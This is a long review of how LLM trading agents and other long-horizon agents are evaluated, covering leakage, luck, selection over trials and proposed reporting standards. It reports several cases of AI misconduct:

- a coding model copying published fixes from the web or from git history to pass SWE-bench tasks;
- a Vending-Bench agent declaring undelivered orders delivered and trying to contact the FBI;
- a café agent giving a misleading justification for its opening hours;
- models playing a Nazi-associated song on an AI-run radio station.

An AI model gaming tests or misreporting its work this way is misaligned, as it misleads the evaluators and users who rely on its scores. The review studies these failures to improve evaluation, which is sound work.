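The market factor is the return of an S&P 500 fund minus that of Treasury bills. Size is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500 fund, and growth is the return of the Nasdaq-100 minus that of the S&P 500 fund. Momentum is the return of recent winners among the 56 stocks minus that of recent losers. The coefficients b₁ to b₄ are the agent's exposures to these four factors. Zhu and colleagues made a similar split for Chinese stocks.

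The table shows averages for the runs with hidden names. Alpha is in percentage points a year.

| Model or strategy | Training cutoff | 2026 return | 2026 beta | 2026 alpha | 2022 return | 2020 return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 8.1% | 0.59 | +1.8 | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | February 2026 | 7.8% | 0.35 | +3.5 | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 7.2% | 0.59 | −1.2 | −5.3% | 16.9% |
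| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 6.3% | 0.70 | −1.6 | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 2.4% | 0.23 | −3.2 | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | −0.6% | 0.19 | −8.7 | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | – | 12.1% | – | – | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | – | 19.0% | – | – | −5.9% | 67.4% |

All six models lost less than the market in 2022 and trailed it in 2026 because they held about half their money in cash, so their smaller losses in 2022 don't show good judgement. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, with each part of the return counted by its absolute size.

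None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. The largest t-statistic in absolute value was 1.79, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That interval is probably too narrow, because Wang treated the 18 combinations of model and period as independent even though all six models traded the same stocks on the same days in each of the three periods.

The trend-following rule made more than every model in 2020 and 2026. However, it was the best of five simple rules that Wang tried, and another of the five lost 6.5% in 2026, so its lead comes partly from picking the best rule. Using a list of companies that turned out to be successful also raised its 2020 return.

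The agents' individual decisions were no better than their returns. Over the five trading days after each of 9,101 buys and sells, the average gain relative to the market was −0.10% (interval −0.30% to 0.09%). The stocks the agents sold later beat the market by 0.32%. When Wang replaced each stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day, the real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. With 91 runs, that 4-point difference from 50 is only about 1.3 standard errors, even if the runs are independent.

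News didn't help either. The five models that traded regularly all favoured stocks with good headlines, but the correlation between a stock's news score and its return over the next week was 0.004. Two of the models earned an average of 0.3 points less without headlines, with an interval for the change of −3.4 to 2.7.

Two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, but the worst was a tiny model that traded only a few times. Without it, the gap shrinks to 5.7 points, barely more than the average difference between seeds. GPT-5.6 Luna's six runs with hidden names in 2026 earned between 1.5% and 16.1%. The lowest and highest of these runs had the same seed and differed only because the model's answers vary and Wang had made small changes to the code.

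Only some of these results come from new data. Every model's cutoff is later than 2022, so the 2020 and 2022 periods are not clean for any of them. The 2026 period (January to 11 November) is clean for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2 3B, but only partly clean for the other three. The overlap matters less than it would for a positive result, because memory should have made the agents look better, and they still showed no alpha.

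A larger gap in the evidence is the choice of models. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, not the vendors' largest, and called each one once per decision without tools or long-term memory. Barton and colleagues included one large model, Claude Fable 5, when they replayed 416 real trading situations from June 2026. They measured how far each model's choices fell short of the best possible ones, and the results for Claude Fable 5 and two much cheaper Qwen models were within 1.1 basis points of each other. But the situations came from only seven days, so the test could not have detected a modest difference in skill.

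### The arithmetic of length

By the earlier rule, a track record's t-statistic is roughly its yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of its length in years. The table shows the average t-statistic for agents with different true Sharpe ratios.

| Length of record | True ratio 0.5 | True ratio 1 | True ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 years | 1 | 2 | 4 |
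| 16 years | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be better than Berkshire Hathaway's record, will have an average t-statistic of 2 after about four years, so it still has a 50% chance of falling short at that point. To have an 80% chance of reaching 2, it needs about eight years, and an agent with a ratio of 0.5 needs 32.

Short contests also rank agents unreliably. Suppose one agent has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, another has no skill, and their returns are independent. Over four months, the better agent will have the higher measured Sharpe ratio only 66% of the time.

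Detecting alpha takes even longer. A single run in rta-bench-1 lasts about a year, and its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. An agent with a true alpha of 3% a year, a strong result for a fund manager, would need about 23 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Wang's 91 insignificant alphas are therefore what one would expect whether the agents have no skill or a little.

For returns that don't follow a bell curve, the required length comes from the deflated Sharpe ratio formula. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado set the score equal to the desired confidence and solved for the number of periods. They call the result the minimum track record length:

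minimum length = 1 + (1 − skew × SR + ((kurt − 1) ÷ 4) × SR²) × (z ÷ (SR − SR\*))²

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, SR\* is the ratio the agent has to beat, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Skew and kurt describe the shape of the returns, as before.

Suppose an agent reports monthly returns with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, or 0.289 a month, and only has to show that its true ratio is above zero. If its returns are normally distributed, it needs 35 months of data. This is less than four years because the threshold of 1.645 is laxer than 2. If the agent instead earns a little in most months and occasionally loses heavily, with a skew of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, it needs 49 months.

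Raising the threshold SR\* has a larger effect. An agent that holds stocks can easily beat a Sharpe ratio of zero, so the stock market's own yearly ratio of about 0.5 is a fairer threshold. The same agent would then need more than 11 years with normal returns and 16 with the lopsided ones. If the agent was the best of several, SR\* should also be raised to account for the number of trials. The minimum backtest length discussed earlier accounts only for the effect of choosing the best agent.

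### Models don't last that long

People don't use the same language model for four years. The two seasons of Alpha Arena were 17 days apart, and in that time GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the time a tester has a convincing live record of a model, people will have long since stopped using it. For the current model, a tester has at most a few months of clean data, which is enough to expose a disastrous agent but not to identify a good one.

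Waiting for the next model doesn't help, because its clean period also starts from zero. Testers have therefore looked for ways to get more evidence from a short period.

### Scoring decisions instead of returns

A run produces one total return but hundreds of decisions. Scoring each buy and sell separately can show whether an agent picks good stocks even when one lucky holding dominates its return. It doesn't get around the arithmetic, though, because

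yearly ratio ≈ (average edge per decision ÷ its standard deviation) × √(independent decisions per year)

Suppose an agent's picks beat the market by an average of 0.2% over five days, with a standard deviation of 4%. If it makes 100 independent decisions a year, about as many as Wang's agents made, its annual ratio is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and it still needs sixteen years of results. To need only one year, it would have to make 1,600 independent decisions in that year.

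An agent's decisions are rarely independent. Stocks bought on the same day tend to rise and fall together, as do stocks from the same sector. If the agent buys a stock on Monday and again on Wednesday, the two five-day returns overlap. An agent that favors fast-growing companies makes much the same bet every week. When the tester pools several agents, they often buy the same stocks, because they read the same headlines and their models were trained on similar text.

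A standard approximation shows how much evidence is lost. If there are n decisions in total, m on each day, and decisions on the same day have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of decisions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If agents make 50 decisions a day for 100 days, and same-day decisions have a correlation of only 0.1, the 5,000 decisions carry about as much information as 850 independent ones. Running ten times as many agents would produce 50,000 decisions but raise the effective number only to about 980. That number can never exceed 1,000, the number of days divided by the correlation, so adding agents can't substitute for running the test for more days.

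Losses of information this large occur in real data. Barton and colleagues found that their intervals were about 2.5 times too narrow when they treated trades as independent, so 6,400 trades contained about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. They now treat the market day as the unit of evidence. This change overturned earlier results that had seemed to show a profitable group of agents. In rta-bench-1, if five-day returns relative to the market have a standard deviation of 4%, the 9,101 decisions contained about as much information as 1,600 independent ones.

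### Pooling seeds and markets

Averaging an agent's results over several seeds reduces the noise that comes from the choice of seed. An average gap of 5.2 points between two seeds implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run, which falls to 2.7 points for the average of three runs and 1 point for the average of twenty. Averaging does not remove the luck of the test period, because every seed shares it. If all twenty runs held technology stocks in a year when technology did well, their average would be precise but misleading.

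Testing an agent in different markets helps more. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 in each of twenty unrelated markets would need less than ten months to reach a combined t-statistic of 2. In practice, most markets fall together in a crisis, so the gain is smaller. Pooling the results also assumes that the agent is similarly skilled in every market, and the LiveTradeBench results show no sign of that.

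### Comparing with random choices

Wang's comparison with random stocks removes the effects of market and sector movements. It uses recorded trades, so it needs no new model calls. It doesn't measure whether an agent chose the right sector or left the market in time, so those abilities need separate comparisons. When Wang drew the replacements from all sectors, the agents' portfolios ranked at the 55th percentile instead of the 48th, so their choice of sectors may have helped slightly.

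Comparing an agent with itself is also useful. When Barton and colleagues ran identical prompt templates as if they were competitors, the results differed by about $3,500, so a gap between two different templates means little unless it is clearly larger.

### Judging the procedure instead of the model

A tester could judge the procedure that produces agents: the rules for choosing a model, writing its prompt, limiting its risk and replacing it when a better one appears. Each new model would then extend the procedure's record instead of restarting it, just as investors don't dismiss a fund's record whenever an analyst leaves.

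Some evidence suggests that the parts around the model matter enough for this to make sense. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports a two-month live test in which the choice among five models affected the results less than the choice of agent design. On Barton and colleagues' second platform, the customer's choice of risk setting largely determined how much an agent borrowed. The agents also picked a cryptocurrency about 1.75 times as often when it ranked just high enough to appear on their screen.

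The procedure has to be fixed in advance, or its record becomes another product of selection. A company that replaces its agent after every bad quarter and publishes only the current agent's results is selecting for luck. Publishing all the results, including the bad quarters, avoids this bias, but the full record may be a poor guide to the newest agent, which could be much better or worse than its predecessors.

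## Do the same errors arise in long tasks outside finance?

Leakage and selection also distort tests in which agents forecast world events, repair software or run simulated shops. Luck is usually easier to rule out in these tests than in markets, because agents differ more from each other and a tester can repeat the task. Leakage is just as hard to rule out as in markets, and in at least one coding test its effect was far larger than the noise.

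### Forecasting questions that give away the answer

To backtest a forecaster, a tester needs questions that already have answers, and this requirement can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A tester in 2025 can use this question because she died in 2022. But a model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can infer the answer without any information about her health, because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

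At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. If a model with an average squared error of 0.20 could work out the answers to 10% of the questions this way, its error would fall to 0.18. That gain of 0.02 is nearly as large as the average gain of 0.024 in the experiment with planted leakage described earlier. Testers can avoid the flaw by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

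Questions written from old news stories have other flaws. Dai and colleagues generated their questions this way, and even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions through shortcuts. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. These shortcuts inflate the scores, but if they are equally common at all dates, they don't explain why the models did worse on later questions.

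Generating questions from news also introduces a form of survivorship bias. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so few of the questions will be about its revenue later that year. A forecaster in 2024 could easily have been asked about that revenue, and the right answer would have been zero.

Ranking many forecasters on one period also rewards gambling. Suppose 100 questions about 2025 all depend on the 2024 US election, and each candidate has a 50% chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 every time and has a squared error of 0.25. One that assumes a winner has an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, but half the time it gets a perfect score. If several models gamble and don't all pick the same candidate, one of them will top the ranking. It is unclear whether current models do this, but the winner of a 2022 human contest admitted to choosing answers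 to maximize the chance of winning. Adding more questions about 2025 doesn't help, because they all depend on the same event. The tester needs several starting dates, so that the election is still undecided at only one of them.

### Software agents that can read the fix

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source software. Each task gives the agent a copy of a project from just before its developers fixed a bug, and automated tests then check the agent's repair. Developers track their changes with Git, which stores earlier versions of the code and a description of each change. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some of the copies also contained later versions, so an agent could list the project's future changes and read the fix. The same data-timing leakage occurs when a trading simulator shows an agent news from after the simulated date.

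The benchmark's maintainers released a fix and said the problem had affected only a tiny fraction of runs. That estimate was uncertain because it came from a quick preliminary search and there was no automatic way to check old runs.

A thorough fix must remove everything later than the starting version but keep the earlier history, which a real programmer would have. Superconductor, a company that found from its logs that agents were searching GitHub for the original fixes, describes a cleanup that keeps the history up to the starting version and deletes other branches, links to the online copy, logs of recent changes and any leftover data. It also blocks direct web access.

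Coding agents with web access can look up the fixes, which are public. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the published fix online and copied it almost word for word in 57% of the runs Cursor examined. In another 9%, the model took the fix from the project's history. With the history removed and web access restricted, its score on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop may be due to losing legitimate sources, such as online documentation. The drop is also much smaller than the share of runs with copied fixes, presumably because the model could have solved many of those tasks itself.

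Even an installed program can leak information. In a task based on a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, which gave the agent a clue that someone had already fixed the bug.

### Twenty-seven private models

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many unreleased models there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 models before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

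If all 27 models were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with intervals of about 21 points on either side. Four other models ranked between them. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good models would gain about 22 points from luck on average.

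The paper's simulation suggests a larger gain, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten models in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the models vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible, because the standard error with 3,000 votes is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should gain about 14 points.

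Part of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. If a company's variants differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score tends to find a better model, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help with that. But the highest score is still partly luck, so it tends to overstate how good the model is.

New votes solve much of this problem because they are out-of-sample. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Under Arena's rules, last updated in April (Arena, 2026), any score based on votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the leaderboard pools old and new votes, the part of the score due to luck halves once there are as many new votes as old ones, and shrinks towards zero as more arrive. A popular leaderboard can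 collect thousands of votes quickly, but comparable evidence about a trading agent takes years to collect.

### How widely long business simulations vary

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a model could keep a simple business going for months. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers through a search engine, orders products by email, tells a helper program to stock the machine, and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

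Each model had five runs. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, but only $476 in its worst run. In its shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and declared the business closed. When the daily fee was still charged, it tried to contact the FBI. With only five runs, the average depends heavily on how many go wrong like this.

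Newer models also vary widely. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with three runs per model. The table shows final assets in thousands of yuan, from a starting balance of 40. The rule-based program orders stock by a standard formula.

| Agent | Average | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Rule-based program | 209 | 2 |
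| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

Three runs are enough to show that GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule-based program in this simulation, because it won all three and its lead is about five standard errors. Three runs are too few to rank the weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished 11,500 yuan ahead of Kimi K3, but the standard error of that difference is about 25,000 yuan.

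*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15 models ten runs at managing an import and export shop. Each run started with a balance of $80,000. The models' average results ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of all runs lost money. Rankings from two separate sets of five runs had a correlation of about 0.9, so the ranking from ten runs was fairly stable.

That stability applies only to one simulated world, because all ten runs took place under the same market conditions, as did all the *AutoVend* runs. As with random seeds in a trading test, more runs under those conditions can't show whether the ranking would hold under others, such as different products or demand.

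When small differences compound, even several runs can mislead. *MANGO Arena* (2026) simulates a supply chain, in which a small change in customer demand can cause much larger swings in factory orders. The researchers ran three games with a fire and three without, then repeated all six with identical settings. In the first set, the fire hardly changed how much one model, Luna, amplified the swings at the factory, but in the second it appeared to increase the amplification sixfold. For one supplier, two runs with the same settings differed 17-fold.

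### Where the analogy with finance fails

A coding task has a clear measure of success, because the program either passes its tests or fails them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on such tasks vary by running agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench problems. Across ten runs of the same agent on all 500 problems, the gap between the best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

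runs per agent ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this gives 36 runs for a difference of one point, nine for two points, and one for ten points.

The arithmetic is the same as for a Sharpe ratio, but the inputs are different. A ten-point difference between coding agents is nearly seven standard deviations, whereas a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 gains only half a standard deviation in an average year. A tester can also repeat a coding task as often as the budget allows, while the 2008 crash happened only once.

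Competition is another difference. Investors can trade away the profit from a known pattern, but a correct software repair still works after everyone has read it. Business simulations fall between the two. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes a version of the vending-machine test in which several agents compete for sales and can undercut each other's prices, so a strategy's value depends on what its rivals do.

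Larger differences between agents make luck less of a problem, but they don't protect against leakage. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points, about nine times the typical standard deviation between runs, when it could no longer look up fixes. Repeating the original test would only have measured the inflated score more precisely.

### Longer tasks, fewer episodes

Lengthening a task usually means running it fewer times. If B is the total budget, L is the cost of one episode, and σ is the standard deviation between episodes, then

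standard error of the average = σ × √(L ÷ B)

With the same budget, episodes 25 times as long produce a standard error five times as large. A Vending-Bench run takes 5 to 10 hours and uses about 25 million tokens, roughly as many as 60 of the coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, which averaged about 430,000 tokens each. The later Vending-Bench 2 covers a full simulated year but still averages each model's results over only five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

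Episodes may also vary more as tasks get longer. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, the first difference was whether the model planned to "search for" a piece of code or "check" the source. One run then looked in a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded. The researchers expect longer tasks to amplify such differences, but they didn't compare tasks of different lengths.

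Daily results within a run aren't independent, so counting each simulated day as a separate test doesn't solve the problem. An agent that orders too much stock on day 5, for example, may still be paying for storage on day 50. Shorter episodes would cost less to run, but they could miss problems that appear only later. In 13 of the 15 *AutoVend* runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning.

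A tester can save some money by copying a run partway through. Pan and colleagues can restore the agent's context and files along with the exact state of the market, then let different models continue from the same day, so that their next decisions can be compared fairly. But 100 continuations from one saved day still share a single history, so a tester also needs starting points from many separate runs.

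### A past that cannot react

A replay records only how the world responded to what people actually did. This matters little for a forecast that nobody acts on, or for a small stock order that barely moves the price. In a coding test, the computer runs the agent's program, so the agent gets a real response. But when an agent sets prices or negotiates, other people's reactions to it may determine the result, and the replay doesn't contain them.

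Petersson describes a café in Stockholm whose manager is an AI agent. When asked to justify the opening hours, the agent said they were the best possible because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. A replay of the café's sales records would have the same flaw, because it would show no customers for any agent that opened an hour earlier.

A simulator fills this gap with assumptions about how customers behave. Shi and colleagues based theirs on sales of 220,128 items from real vending machines, and it reproduced total sales in a later period to within 0.7%. But they assumed how sensitive customers are to prices and did not check this against real behaviour. An agent that earns a lot by changing prices has therefore shown that it can exploit the simulator's assumptions, but real customers might respond differently.

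Tests in real businesses show how people actually react to an agent's decisions, but they can't be rerun under the same conditions. The café lost money for several months under Gemini 3.1 Pro and seemed to do better under GPT-5.5. But Gemini managed it during the publicity around the opening, so the two models faced different conditions.

Petersson's company, Andon Labs, tries to combine the two approaches by copying a real business with its full history and continuing it in simulation. At a radio station run by an AI agent, Gemini had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. The company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A model that never played the song in 25 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 11%. The method works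 best for the first few decisions after the copy, because every listener response after that point is simulated.

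## What would a credible evaluation of a long-horizon agent have to report?

In 2026, researchers published at least six proposals for what a study of a trading agent should report. The proposals broadly agree that the agent must see only information available at the time and that returns must account for trading costs. They differ most on the reporting of trials. Of the five proposals below that list specific requirements, only one requires a full record of what the researchers tried, and none requires a statement of the smallest effect the test could have detected.

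### Matching the claim to the evidence

The sixth proposal, *The Alpha Illusion* by Ye and colleagues (2026), is mainly about which claims a result can support. According to harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, the paper separates four levels of claim: a historical backtest, a prototype, a deployable system, and autonomous trading ability. Each level requires its own minimum evidence, and the paper adds six reporting protocols so that readers can tell which level a study has reached. Ye and colleagues accept exploratory work, but they object to researchers presenting a high Sharpe ratio from a short test, often within the model's training period, as progress towards deployment.

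They also argue that three problems would remain even with a clean test: a model's stated confidence is not a probability anyone can trade on, a good explanation does not produce good orders, and a model's built-in preferences can act as an undisclosed exposure. They would rather use language models to extract information from news and filings, and use separate quantitative models for forecasts and position sizes.

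Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reran the agent TradingAgents on five stocks over one year and got a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. The standard error was about 1, so neither figure can be distinguished from zero. The paper is about better reporting, but it notes that its own published results don't let readers reconstruct the ratio or account for all the costs.

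Barton and colleagues mark each of their own headline results as firm or provisional. A firm result must come from a registered analysis, have its uncertainty calculated by market day, and still hold when they remove parts of the system. They retracted three earlier results. Grading each claim separately seems better than grading a whole paper, because one study can have good evidence about how agents behave and poor evidence about whether they make money.

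### Five sets of requirements

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pass-or-fail checklist for five biases. Two are look-ahead bias and survivorship bias. Narrative bias means giving a convincing explanation that the evidence doesn't support. Objective bias comes from training that rewards confident guesses, and cost bias comes from ignoring trading costs, computing costs and delays. A study that fails any part can claim only to be a proof of concept or a stress test. But the checklist doesn't test whether a result came from luck, so a team could try 200 configurations, report the best, and pass every part.

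Xia and colleagues list seven recommendations and say which apply to which kind of study. For example, a tool that only scores news needs correct timing but no model of trading costs. They recommend a frozen holdout for agents that search for strategies. They also want a limit on how often an agent may revise a decision, because repeated revision is also a search. Their survey discusses models' memory of the past, but the seven recommendations do not mention the training cutoff or the number of trials.

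*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) sets five minimum standards and scores eight published systems against them. No system meets more than two. The paper names overfitting as a common failure, and its remedy is to report results for several non-overlapping periods. That helps, but a team can still choose the configuration that did best across all of those periods.

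*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds its requirements into software. An agent manages $1 million in S&P 500 stocks, and each run produces a contamination certificate, a report on whether the portfolio stayed within its risk limits, and a list of possible biases. The software also recalculates the return with trading costs at zero, half, one and a half times, and twice the assumed level. The bias list always includes a warning about repeated testing, but not a count of the trials.

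Xu and colleagues have the most complete proposal. They want the log to include unsuccessful candidates, changes made after someone saw the returns, and the decision to stop searching.

| Proposal | Model's memory | Number of trials | Failed companies | Trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Test period must respect the latest date in the training data | Not covered | Included until they disappear | Fees, spread, price impact, delay, computing |
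| Xia and colleagues | Not in the seven recommendations | Frozen holdout, no count | Treatment of survivorship stated | Fees, spread, price impact |
| Nguyen and Pham | Test after training, or a control | Several periods, no count | Index members at each date | Fees, spread, price impact |
| Cai and colleagues | Certificate | Warning, no count | Index members at each date | Spread only |
| Xu and colleagues | Record for every model and test period | Full log | Members and departures at each date | Fees, spread, price impact, financing, delay, computing |

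Counts of how many studies already comply vary widely between reviews. Kong and colleagues examined 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias and only two (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias. No single bias was mentioned in more than 28% of the papers. Xia and colleagues judged that 48 of 80 trading studies had some control for survivorship bias. Xu and colleagues looked for an actual procedure in 14 studies and found none that reconstructed past membership or handled companies that left.

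The samples differ, since many of the 164 papers don't test a trading strategy. The standards also differ, and the strictest is the most relevant to deciding whether to believe a reported return. A paper can acknowledge the problem of failed companies and still leave them out of its data.

Xu and colleagues also found no correction for the number of trials in any of the 18 studies they reviewed. FinMem's developers, for instance, chose the attitude to risk that gave the agent its highest return in the test period. They ran five repeats and a significance test, but neither corrects for choosing the setting this way.

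### Ten requirements in order

The following list draws on these proposals and the experiments discussed earlier. Requirements inferred from the experiments, rather than taken from an established proposal, are labeled as inferences.

1. State the claim, the benchmark and the level of evidence before the final test. Otherwise a team that loses to the S&P 500 can switch to a benchmark it beat. Ye, Kong, Xu and their colleagues all propose some version of this.

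2. Freeze the agent, including its model version, prompt, tools and rules for updating its memory. Without this, nobody knows which agent earned the score. Ren and colleagues note that vendors can change a hosted model without the user changing anything. Xu and colleagues ask for a record of every model version, and Xia and colleagues ask for a way to reverse updates.

3. Log every trial, with its returns, so that others can correct the winner's score for luck. The log itself is an established proposal. Making the scoring program write it automatically is an inference from Gençay's experiments.

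4. Use point-in-time data that include companies that later failed. All five sets of requirements address survivorship. Kong and colleagues add a useful check, which is to report what share of the observations comes from companies that later left the market.

5. Plant leaks in the simulator and report how many the checks catch. Cai and colleagues test their software's date filter, and Xu and colleagues suggest trying to reach future data on purpose. Requiring a published detection rate is an inference from Wang's planted leaks, a quarter of which the first version of the check missed.

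6. Supply one outside reference for training-data leakage, such as a clean control model. Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone can't separate memory from legitimate knowledge. Xu and colleagues already ask for a control where exposure is unresolved. A test that starts well after the training cutoff can probably do without one.

7. Run several seeds and report all of them, because a single run may be a lucky one. Xu and colleagues set a minimum of three complete runs.

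8. Report returns after costs, together with exposure, alpha and simple baselines. This is Wang's recommendation, with an S&P 500 fund, an equal-weight portfolio and a trend-following rule as the baselines.

9. State the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. None of the five sets of requirements asks for this, so it is an inference from the arithmetic of short records. Without it, readers can't tell whether "no significant alpha" means that the agent lacks skill or that the test was too short.

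10. Finish on a holdout or live period, opened once, with an end date fixed in advance. Several of the proposals call for protected final data. Opening it only once follows Zhang's search system, and the fixed end date is an inference from the p-values that rose and fell as Barton and colleagues' data came in.

Cai and colleagues' results show why requirements 7 to 9 are necessary. They gave five models the same analysts' scores for up to 50 stocks, and each model built a portfolio and held it for two months. Splitting the money equally among the top-ranked stocks earned 8.0% with scores from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 7.2% with scores from GPT-5. In the main comparison, no model beat the equal split with DeepSeek-V3.2's scores, but four of the five beat it with GPT-5's. Comparing the models only with cash would not have revealed this difference.

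GPT-5 built the best of the models' portfolios in that test but came last when the models traded every day. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in the daily test, with a return of 13.7% and an annualized Sharpe ratio of 4.32, against 2.01 for an S&P 500 fund. But the test lasted only 44 days, so Claude's ratio has a standard error of about 2.4, and each model was run only once. The researchers had also adjusted their prompts on overlapping data. For these reasons, they don't claim alpha. *CLQT* (2026), a rival benchmark, lists the single frozen window among the limitations of such tests.

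### An invented agent with a Sharpe ratio of 2.2

Suppose a company says its stock-picking agent is ready to manage clients' money. Over one year of past data, or 250 trading days, the agent returned 37% while Treasury bills paid 4%. The volatility of its returns was 15%, so its Sharpe ratio was (37 − 4) ÷ 15 = 2.2. The company had tried 200 configurations on that year's data and reported the best.

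Under the first requirement, the company can't claim that the agent is "ready for clients' money", because that is a claim about deployment and the company has only a historical backtest. It can say at most that this agent would have achieved a ratio of 2.2.

Freezing the agent raises another problem, because the company had rewritten the prompt in September, after a bad August, and then replayed the whole year with the new version. No investor could have used that prompt in January, so the 2.2 figure measures how well a prompt written with hindsight fits the year.

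The trial log removes the claim of skill. If the agent had been the only trial, its deflated Sharpe ratio would be about 0.99, well above the usual threshold of 0.95. The best of 200 independent, worthless agents would average 2.77 over one year, however, and against that hurdle the score is

Φ((2.2 − 2.77) × 0.993) = Φ(−0.57) ≈ 0.29

where 0.993 is the small adjustment for sample length and the measured ratio, assuming normally distributed returns. The company may object that its 200 configurations were nearly identical. If they amounted to 20 independent trials, the score would be 0.62. It passes with two independent trials and already fails with three.

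The analysis so far is enough to judge whether the company has proved its claim. The company may continue the analysis to decide whether the agent deserves a new test. The table uses a constant volatility of 15% for simplicity.

| Requirement | What the tester finds | Sharpe ratio | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | A historical backtest presented as a deployable system | 2.2 | The agent would have earned this return |
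| 2. Frozen agent | The prompt dates from September | 2.2 | A prompt written with hindsight fits this year well |
| 3. Trial log | 200 trials, deflated score of 0.29 | 2.2 | The result is no better than luck could produce |
| 4. Point-in-time data | Return falls to 31% with the companies listed at the time | 1.8 | The same, with a smaller return |
| 5. Planted leaks | A failed check leads to an error in headline times; return falls to 25% | 1.4 | The same, in a simulator that passes its checks |
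| 6. Outside reference | Control model leaves a wide range for leakage, including zero | 1.4 | The return may include memory |
| 7. Seeds | Ten runs return 22% on average | 1.2 | The original run was luckier than most |
| 8. Costs and exposure | Costs take 1 point; exposure explains 15 of the remaining 17 | 1.1 | The agent mostly earned the market's return |
| 9. Detectable effect | One year could reliably detect an alpha of about 22 points | 1.1 | An alpha of 2 points is neither shown nor ruled out |
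| 10. Live period | Six months within its risk limits, alpha of 1 point | – | A working prototype with no demonstrated skill |

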